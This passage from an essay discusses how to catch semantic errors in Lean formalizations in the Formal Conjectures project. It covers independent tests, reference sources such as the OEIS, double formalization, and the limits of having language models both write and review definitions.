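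This objection applies more to misunderstandings than to slips. The comments above `HasPolynomialGrowth` and `HasOddCoeffs` described the right notions, so whoever wrote the definitions apparently knew what they meant but overlooked how Lean would interpret the formulas. Tests they wrote themselves could have exposed both mistakes, and probably many of the other semantic errors that contributors have fixed in Formal Conjectures.

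If a formalizer has misunderstood a definition, the tests to catch the mistake have to come from an independent source. This can be existing reference material. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences lists the first terms of a sequence before anyone formalizes it, and textbooks contain worked examples. Outside reviewers can also add tests that the formalizer did not think of. The Liquid Tensor Experiment's team encouraged readers to explore its definitions by writing further examples.

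A stronger check is to have two people formalize the definition from the source independently, and then try to prove the two versions equivalent. If only one version counts 1 as prime, the proof fails at 1, but if both do, it succeeds and the mistake remains. Shared mistakes are more likely when both people work from the same faulty text. Two careful formalizers of Erdős problem 918 could both have copied "exactly ℵ₀" from the paper that uses that wording, so it helps if they start from different sources.

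Two language models, or two runs of one model, may be less independent than two people. When Taylor and colleagues had GPT-5.1 both translate textbook exercises and check the translations, human experts still found 33 issues. Buzzard has always opposed trusting AI to formalize definitions, but most recent submissions to Formal Conjectures were written with AI tools, and reviewers increasingly use language models too. If the author's model and the reviewer's model misread a source in the same way, only the human reviewer can catch the mistake.
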